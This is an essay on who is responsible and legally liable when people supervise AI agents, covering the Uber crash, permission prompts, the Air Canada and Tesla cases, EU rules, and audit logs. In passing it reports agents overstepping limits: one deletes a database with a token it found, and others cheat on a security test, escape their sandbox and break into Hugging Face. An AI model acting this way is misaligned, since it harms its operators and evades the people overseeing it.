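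| Arizona's transport department | Supervised the testing of automated vehicles too loosely | Received criticism from the NTSB |

Uber disabled the Volvo's emergency braking because the Volvo's radar might have interfered with Uber's own. In a reconstruction of the crash, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy pedestrian or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber had removed the second crew member about five months before the crash. According to the NTSB, Herzberg also contributed to the crash by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

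Prosecutors first charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported. Her lawyers disputed the finding that she had been watching a television show, and said the show was playing on one phone while she looked at work messages on another. At the sentencing in 2023, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

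Vasquez had a working brake and enough time, so she bears some responsibility for failing to watch the road. But people are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures, as the NTSB concluded. Uber could predict that some driver would eventually look away, even if it couldn't predict which one or when, and Uber decided how much protection would remain when that happened.

The case therefore fits Elish's idea only in part. Holding Vasquez responsible wasn't a mistake, but she was the only person criminally charged, even though she had no say in the decisions that made her lapse so dangerous. The timing fits better, because Tempe's police chief said within days of the crash that Uber would likely not be at fault, and the software failures became public only two months later.

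How investigators classify causes can also shift blame. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's failures as "contributing" factors. The website Visual Expert calls this highly surprising given the evidence the NTSB accepted. The NTSB says it doesn't assign blame, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the crash as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as the safety magazine ISHN reported. But readers who see only the probable cause will learn about the driver's inattention and not about Uber's failures.

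### Fewer choices, less sense of responsibility

A designer can prevent some mistakes by giving the supervisor fewer actions to choose from. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the supervisor's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone for ten rounds. In each round, they watched a short flight video until an alarm signalled a problem, such as bad weather. They then saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

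Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six actions, or a simulated AI system limited them to four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, the permitted actions always included the correct one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI system and its developer were for that crash.

People with one permitted action chose correctly more often than the other groups and decided faster, but they felt less responsible for the crash. They also felt they had done less to cause it and understood less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly in accuracy or felt responsibility.

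The responsibility that participants assigned to the developer did not differ significantly between groups, even when they held themselves less responsible for the crash. Their ratings of the AI system's responsibility did differ between the one-action and six-action groups, although the paper's abstract reports no change.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because, in the nine rounds that counted, someone with a single permitted action could have scored 100% by clicking it without looking. Software could have done the same without a person. The experiment doesn't show how people perform when the AI system rules out the right action and leaves a wrong one, which is when a supervisor would be most useful. Participants also had little experience with such work, and no real drone was at risk.

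The last round is more revealing because no available action could have prevented the crash. People with six choices had no more real control over it than people with one, yet they felt more responsible, perhaps because they suspected that another choice would have worked. In this experiment, people's sense of responsibility depended on how much choice they seemed to have. An employer could exploit this by giving reviewers several options that make no real difference. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such pseudo-options.

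The experiment therefore shows a trade-off between accuracy and feeling responsible, which is different from being responsible. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* also describes growing evidence that AI lowers users' sense of responsibility for decisions. The drone experiment didn't test whether people who feel less responsible also check less carefully. An employer wouldn't need a person to click the button if the AI system were always right. But if people who feel less responsible do check less carefully, giving them only one permitted action would be most dangerous with a system that is usually right but not always.

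### Does a click on "approve" make someone responsible?

A permission prompt gives its user about as little choice as the most restricted group had in the drone experiment. Elish describes an early version of such a prompt from 2015, when Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal.

Suppose a shop owner has answered 80 prompts by late evening, and the next one shows a line of code that deletes her customer records. She approves it. Her click influenced the outcome, because the agent would otherwise have waited. But she didn't know the code would delete anything, so she doesn't meet the knowledge requirement for responsibility for the deletion. She is responsible for the less serious mistake of approving a command she didn't understand.

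Her mistake is also very common, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed. Whoever designed the prompts could therefore foresee it and was better placed to prevent it, though this doesn't excuse her completely. If she turned off a clearer warning or insisted on working while exhausted, some responsibility may go back to that choice, as with the drunk driver in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example. If an employer set the pace, more of the responsibility belongs to the employer.

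By contrast, an engineer who reads "This permanently deletes the live database and all its backups" and approves is responsible for the deletion, though perhaps not alone. She knows the effect, she can refuse, and nobody has worn her down. A warning makes her responsible in this way only if it includes information about the specific action. A notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't help her judge a particular command, but the provider can cite it afterwards in its own defense.

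Grigorev, who lost his course platform, falls between these two. He had knowingly turned down safer arrangements, but he didn't know what his final approval covered. He is more clearly responsible for the risks he accepted earlier than for that approval.

Sometimes the person who approves an action knows it is wrong but cannot stop it. If a manager routinely reverses every refusal, a bad refund will be paid whether or not the employee approves it. She may still be at fault for not reporting the problem, but someone who sees only her name in the log would overestimate her part in the loss.

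### The agent or its user?

When an agent acts without asking, people tend to argue about whether to blame the agent or its user. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, Aquino (2026) first writes that Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, accidentally deleted his company's database, then corrects this to say that his AI agent did. By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task when it had a problem with its login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a digital key) that it found in an unrelated file. People also disputed whether an AI coding tool or its user had caused an Amazon cloud outage reported in early 2026.

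Such disputes leave out most of the people involved. In the PocketOS case, somebody left the token where the agent could find it, somebody decided what the token could do, and the cloud provider let one command wipe the backups as well. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that calling an agent "autonomous" draws attention away from such decisions. Engineers use the word for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a being that can set moral rules for itself. Medsker and Virmani hold that no current AI system can set such rules, so an agent can cause a deletion without being morally responsible for it.

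This argument shows that people made the decisions behind an accident, but not that any of them could have foreseen it. Medsker and Virmani acknowledge that an agent's behaviour results from its training, design and inputs in ways that no single person fully controls. Several people at a company can each make a small, reasonable decision without anyone understanding what those decisions will do together.

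### Answering for a decision someone else made

Some employees have to answer for AI decisions they never approved. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors received suggestions from the system but made the final decision themselves. In the banks, automated systems approved or refused loans, and employees had to explain the results to customers.

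One loan officer had two customers in very similar situations, but only one got a loan. All he could tell the other was "I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed natural disasters or problems with medical insurance. They thought the system had missed these circumstances, but they had few ways to add them or change the result. By the requirements of knowledge and influence, these employees weren't responsible for the refusals, but they still had to face the customers. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", because employees remain accountable after the authority to decide has moved to the system.

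In the management jobs, people had to justify departing from the AI system's recommendation but not following it. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." This can discourage people from correcting errors. Suppose an employer blames a reviewer three times as much for wrongly refusing a refund as for wrongly approving one. If *p* is the probability that the refund is wrong, she can expect less blame for refusing only when 3(1 − *p*) < *p*, so she must be more than 75% sure that it is wrong. If the agent is usually right, she will rarely be that sure. An employer who wants her to object more often has to blame her less for wrongly refusing refunds.

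The interviews can't show how common these situations are because they covered only 16 people. Every worker who had to explain an AI system's decisions was in finance, so the problem could partly reflect how banks work. But SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that a larger field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology found something similar. Having to explain decisions often pushed employees to go along with the AI if they had no ongoing chance to learn from those who heard the explanations.

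### One named owner for every agent

A popular remedy is to name one person who is accountable for each agent. The consultancy Bain wants companies to be able to trace every action to the person who authorised it, and to keep a central register of each agent's owner, permissions and degree of autonomy. An owner has a reason to set limits before an accident, and other employees know whom to call during one. The owner is also responsible for switching off an agent that keeps running after its project has ended.

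Naming an owner also makes it harder for everyone to pass the blame. SmarterArticles summarises a paper in the journal *Digital Society* that describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's workflow. At the retailer, one team might choose the model, another write the refund policy and a third connect the payment system, while a courier supplies the delivery dates. After a wrong payment, each can say it relied on the others.

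In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who responded agreed. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore described the danger as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University disagreed, saying that such governance doesn't necessarily fail. The article about the panel recommended naming an accountable human for every decision, and also recommended that developers and deployers share responsibility. The vote isn't evidence for naming an accountable human, because the question didn't mention it.

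SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations. A company can name an owner in a minute, but sharing responsibility properly takes far more work, and courts, regulators and newspapers will look for the named owner first. That owner may be an employee who signed off on an agent that she didn't design, can't fully inspect and has little power to stop. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* adds that a manager who tells an agent to fill vacancies faster has set a goal and left the method to the agent. She is the named owner of the result, though nobody chose the criteria the agent used to reject people.

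*Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*, an excerpt on bobmorris.biz from an MIT Sloan Management Review article, uses the Uber crash to argue that leaders should build shared accounts of what happened instead of assigning blame. That may help a company learn from an accident, because employees who fear punishment have a reason to hide mistakes. But a rejected applicant needs someone who must reply to her and can change the decision.

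The objection to named owners is strongest when the owner is the person nearest to the agent. In the Uber crash, Vasquez could brake, but she couldn't bring back the second crew member or switch the Volvo's emergency braking on again. The owner of that test programme should have been someone who could do both. For the refund agent, this suggests naming the manager who sets the payment limits and staffing and can cut off the agent's access to the payment system. The employee who answers the prompts would still be responsible for refusing payments she can see are wrong.

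In a company with hundreds of agents, a senior owner may have the power to change or withdraw an agent but know very little about what it does each day, while the employees who know it well can't change it. The company can limit each senior owner to as many agents as she can understand. It can also let the employees who work with an agent stop it without having to defend the decision first.

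## Who is legally liable for an agent's actions, and what records does that take?

Naming an owner for each agent doesn't settle who must compensate a customer when the agent does damage. Legal liability can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an initiative backed by the Ministry of Justice, concluded in a 2026 statement that AI has no legal personhood, so it can't be liable for harm, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*. Anyone who suffers a loss therefore has to find a responsible person or company, and usually has to prove what happened.

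### A chatbot's wrong answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt flew and then applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

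Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

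The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. This matters for companies that expect users to catch a chatbot's mistakes, though the tribunal didn't consider whether a clear warning beside the answer would have made a difference.

Much of the case depended on records. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the answer. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced. It also offered no evidence of the correct fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of 380 dollars per flight. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal's ruling was not a court decision. The case also concerned a system that only gave information.

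### Was the supervision reasonable?

Negligence generally requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the UKJT's view that these requirements will often be easy to apply to AI. Supervision matters mainly in deciding whether there was a breach. If the refund agent sends a customer's money to a stranger, the retailer can argue that an employee approved every payment. The customer can reply that the employee had 400 payments to approve that day and that the approval prompt didn't show the account.

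A company can't easily claim that it didn't foresee an agent exceeding its authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions put such harm within what a deployer knows or ought to know. The same reasoning could extend to supervisors' mistakes. Anthropic has published how rarely its testers refused a dangerous command, so a claimant could argue that a company should not have relied on permission prompts alone. But negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a retailer that capped refunds, tested its reviewers and acted on the results might escape liability for a mistake its reviewers missed.

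Some lawyers doubt that AI needs special legal treatment. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, challenges the common assumption that existing tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, can't handle opaque and unpredictable systems. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce agrees that English law can already resolve most disputes, but expects that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. That leaves more of the risk with the businesses that deploy the models. The taskforce's statement isn't law, though English judges have adopted some of its earlier statements.

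### Employers, principals and contracts

An employer is usually liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, which lawyers call vicarious liability. If the employee carelessly approves the payment to a stranger, the customer can claim from the retailer even if the retailer trained and supervised her well. Without an employee approving payments, the customer would have to show that the retailer itself was careless or broke a contract.

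In law, an agent is someone who can bind another person, the principal, by acting on the principal's behalf. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) summarises an argument that "AI agent" is only a technological label, because software can't give legal assent, hold property or bear responsibility. *The Phantom Agent* argues that courts can still attribute an AI agent's conduct to human principals under existing rules, as they already do for corporations.

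It is unclear who an AI agent's principal is. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that agency law presupposes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) adds that principals traditionally control human agents through incentives and monitoring, which may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed.

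An organisation keeps some duties even when it gives the work to someone else. The UKJT's final statement discusses these "non-delegable duties", and Mills & Reeve gives healthcare as an example of a sector where they may leave organisations liable for harm from AI. A hospital with such a duty couldn't defend itself just by showing that it had chosen a reputable system and a competent supervisor.

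Contracts often determine which company is liable. A retailer's agreement with its provider may cap the provider's liability, or it may require the retailer to review every payment, and the retailer could then lose its claim if it missed a review. An agent's purchase can also bind a buyer who never reviewed it. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, US and Indian legislation recognises contracts that electronic agents form.

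### An inattentive driver and a car maker

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. In June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) rejected that argument and let a design-defect claim go to a jury. Judge Beth Bloom reasoned that an injury can have several substantial causes. She also found enough evidence for a jury to find that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent and that Tesla could have reduced this danger.

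The dispute about Autopilot's monitoring resembles the problem with permission prompts. Autopilot used the force of a driver's hands on the steering wheel to judge whether he was engaged. Tesla said the car had detected McGee's hands during the 20 seconds before the crash, but he was still looking for his phone. A click on "approve" shows that someone was at the keyboard, but not that she read the prompt.

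In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It held Tesla liable for more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled separately. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, so the verdict could still be overturned.

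Four industry groups have asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) argues that McGee was steering and accelerating himself, that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that makers needn't warn people about obvious dangers. It adds that extra safety features have drawbacks, such as braking for hazards that aren't there, and that makers who fear huge verdicts will leave out useful technology. The trial court had heard expert evidence that General Motors and Ford already restricted their systems to controlled highways. This evidence weakens the claim that Tesla had no practical alternative, but doesn't show that such a limit was standard in 2019.

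Under one of Florida's tests, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous. An injured customer might argue that an agent should have listed the records a command would delete instead of displaying a line of code. She would still have to prove that the list would have made a difference.

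The verdict may help bystanders more than supervisors. Marquette University Law School notes that if McGee had been the one injured, he would have recovered nothing in most US states because he bore most of the fault. A shop owner who approves the deletion of her own records is in a similar position. Many US courts also restrict tort claims for purely financial losses, so her contract with the provider may matter more than tort law.

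### The EU's new rules for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes producers strictly liable for defects, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, this includes defects that arise from what a system learns after deployment. A court presumes a product was defective if the producer withholds technical evidence the court ordered it to disclose, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Once the AI Act's oversight requirements apply, a missing stop control could therefore help a claimant.

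Under the directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the producer owes the victim. If a defective agent and an inattentive supervisor both contribute to a customer's injury, she can claim the full amount from the producer. In the Florida case, by contrast, the jury's division of fault made Tesla responsible for only a third of the compensation. The producer's liability under the directive can fall if the customer was herself at fault.

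The directive will not help in many agent accidents. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. PocketOS could not have used it to claim for its customer database, and a job applicant whom an agent unfairly rejected could not claim under it either. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

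### Sorting agents like dogs and wolves

All these routes depend on finding someone to sue. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet while trying to cheat on a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) describes as many as 1,200 agents coordinating through a message board they had made, and discusses whether agency law, vicarious liability or strict liability would apply. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that no established legal doctrine covers the failures of autonomous agents.

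A group at Harvard has proposed sorting AI agents by how dangerous they are and whether an accountable owner controls them. The idea draws on medieval English law, which treated dogs, foxes and wolves differently (Farrar, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, 2026; Harvard Gazette, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, 2026). The examples in the table come from these two articles.

| Class | Danger | Accountable owner | Example |
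|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that prioritises emergency patients |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) describes a legal proposal in which an agent with an owner would carry a "digital collar" that identifies the owner and describes what the agent can do. An agent without an owner could incorporate, but would need assets or insurance to use the open network. Boddy et al. expect that some ownerless agents would choose to incorporate to gain access, much as wolves may have domesticated themselves by staying near villages for food.

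A common objection is that every agent has an owner, because a person made it or made the agent that made it. Jordi Weinstock, who helped develop the classification, replies in the Harvard Gazette that thousands of layers of agents could make the connection to a person impossible to trace, and that some agents may keep running after everyone has forgotten them. That could happen, but an agent can be out of control and still have a known owner. In Farrar's example of a wolf-like incident, the attack on Hugging Face, the agents belonged to OpenAI.

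Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports another objection from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asks what a court could do to an agent that has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Compulsory insurance would compensate victims but wouldn't necessarily deter the agent. The comparison with animals also has limits. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) notes that a state can kill a dangerous animal as a last resort but can't remove an agent from a system whose records nobody can change, such as some blockchains.

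*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971 so that a user who knows an agent is dangerous and loses control of it is liable regardless of fault. But if agents misbehave rarely and at random, a user may have no way of knowing that hers is dangerous.

Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose a different solution, the "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AI systems run. It would tie each action to a human owner. It would also hold the computing power and other resources that the AI systems need, giving them a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Arbel and co-authors expect A-corps to become stable entities that respond to the threat of liability. Unlike a collar, this would address the problem that software can be copied or altered until it is unclear which agent a penalty is meant to influence. But the prediction depends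 on AI systems responding to incentives as the theory assumes. An owner could also put very little money into an A-corp, so protecting victims would still require compulsory insurance or minimum assets.

### One disputed purchase

Suppose the retailer needs 800 mailing boxes. Its supplier sells them in packs of 25 for 30 dollars a pack, so the agent should order 32 packs for 960 dollars. Instead it orders 800 packs, or 20,000 boxes, for 24,000 dollars. Orders above 1,000 dollars need approval, and an employee approves this one. The supplier prints the retailer's logo on the boxes and refuses to take them back. To decide who should bear the extra 23,040 dollars, the parties need a log they can use to answer five questions.

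| Question | What the log should contain | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised what? | The manager's instructions and spending limits, with their dates | Whether the order exceeded the agent's authority |
| What did the agent see? | A copy of the supplier's page at the time | Whether the page made the pack size clear |
| What did it do? | The exact order, the software version and the supplier's reply | Whether the agent, or a later system, changed the quantity |
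| Who approved? | The employee's verified identity and the time | Whether someone with authority accepted the order |
| What was she shown? | The prompt exactly as it appeared on her screen | Whether she could have noticed the mistake |

If the supplier's page listed the price of 800 boxes as 30 dollars, the retailer has a good argument against the supplier. If the page was clear but the prompt showed only "Mailing boxes, quantity 800", the retailer may have a contract claim against the provider, unless the retailer's own staff had removed the price from the prompt. If the prompt showed 24,000 dollars, the employee was probably careless, but the retailer will still owe the supplier. The retailer's best remaining argument may be that the supplier must have noticed that an order 25 times the usual size was a mistake.

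An ordinary log often leaves out the supplier's page and the prompt. The retailer can't reliably reconstruct either one, because the page may change the next day and a software update may alter the prompt. If the log records only "order approved, 14:02", the employee looks responsible whatever was on her screen, and she can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Records from development can matter too. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using a system's operating characteristics as evidence of human fault. For example, test results might show that a provider knew its agent confused packs with single items.

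### Logging duties and identifiers

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Like the oversight duties, these rules will apply to the uses in Annex III from December 2027, but they don't cover an agent that orders boxes. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must identify the people who verified a match, but the Act doesn't expressly require a copy of what they saw. The six-month minimum is also shorter than the three years an injured person generally has to sue under the Product Liability Directive.

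A log kept by one company is of little use to an outsider who doesn't know whose agent acted. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, therefore want shared technical systems outside the agent, including systems that attribute its actions to particular users or organisations. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register of agents, because the law can work only if people can identify who is responsible, trace causes, establish authority and find money for compensation.

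An identifier helps show which company an agent belongs to and partly helps show what the agent was authorized to do. If a retailer's agent places a 24,000-dollar order, the supplier could use the identifier to confirm that the agent belongs to the retailer, but would also need to know whether the retailer had let it spend that much. If the agent passes work to other agents, each needs a link back to the same company. An outsider who hijacks an agent also takes over its valid identifier, so the retailer might be blamed for an order it never wanted.

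Nobody has settled who should control such identifiers. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* uses a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity to contrast a system in which each platform could set its own rules for agents with open standards that would let an agent prove its identity and authority anywhere.

### Signed permission to buy

A digital signature can show that nobody has changed an authorisation since the buyer signed it. The buyer's device creates the signature from the text and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly that text. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If the buyer is present, she signs a "cart mandate" that lists the items and the price. If she will be absent, she signs an "intent mandate" beforehand with conditions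 such as the product, a price limit and an expiry date. The agent may then buy when it finds an offer that meets them. The payment company also receives a record of whether the buyer was present.

If the manager had signed an intent mandate for mailing boxes at up to 1,000 dollars, the payment system could have refused the 24,000-dollar order before any money moved. A mandate can therefore prevent a loss as well as document it, but the system can enforce only the conditions the buyer wrote down. If the agent had bought 800 boxes of the wrong size for 900 dollars, the purchase would have met every condition, and the signature would have helped the supplier prove that the retailer had agreed to it.

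### What a record can't prove

A valid signature proves that somebody used the employee's key to sign a particular text. It doesn't prove that she held the device, read the text, or understood "quantity 800" to mean 20,000 boxes. The time she took is some evidence of whether she read it. If she approved a long prompt in one second, she almost certainly didn't. A delay of three minutes doesn't show that she did, because she may have been answering the phone.

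The retailer can collect better evidence by making the person approving the order do something that requires understanding, such as typing the number of boxes and the total price first. A correct answer proves only that the person understood those two facts.

The agent's own account has a similar weakness, because the reasoning it writes down may not be the real reason for what it did. A log can still reliably show which page the agent opened and which order it sent. But a log is only as trustworthy as the party that keeps it, which is often a party to the dispute. During the Tesla trial, there were suggestions that the company had deleted data from the crash. Tampering is easier to detect if an outsider holds a copy or the system reveals later changes, but neither safeguard can recover information that nobody recorded.
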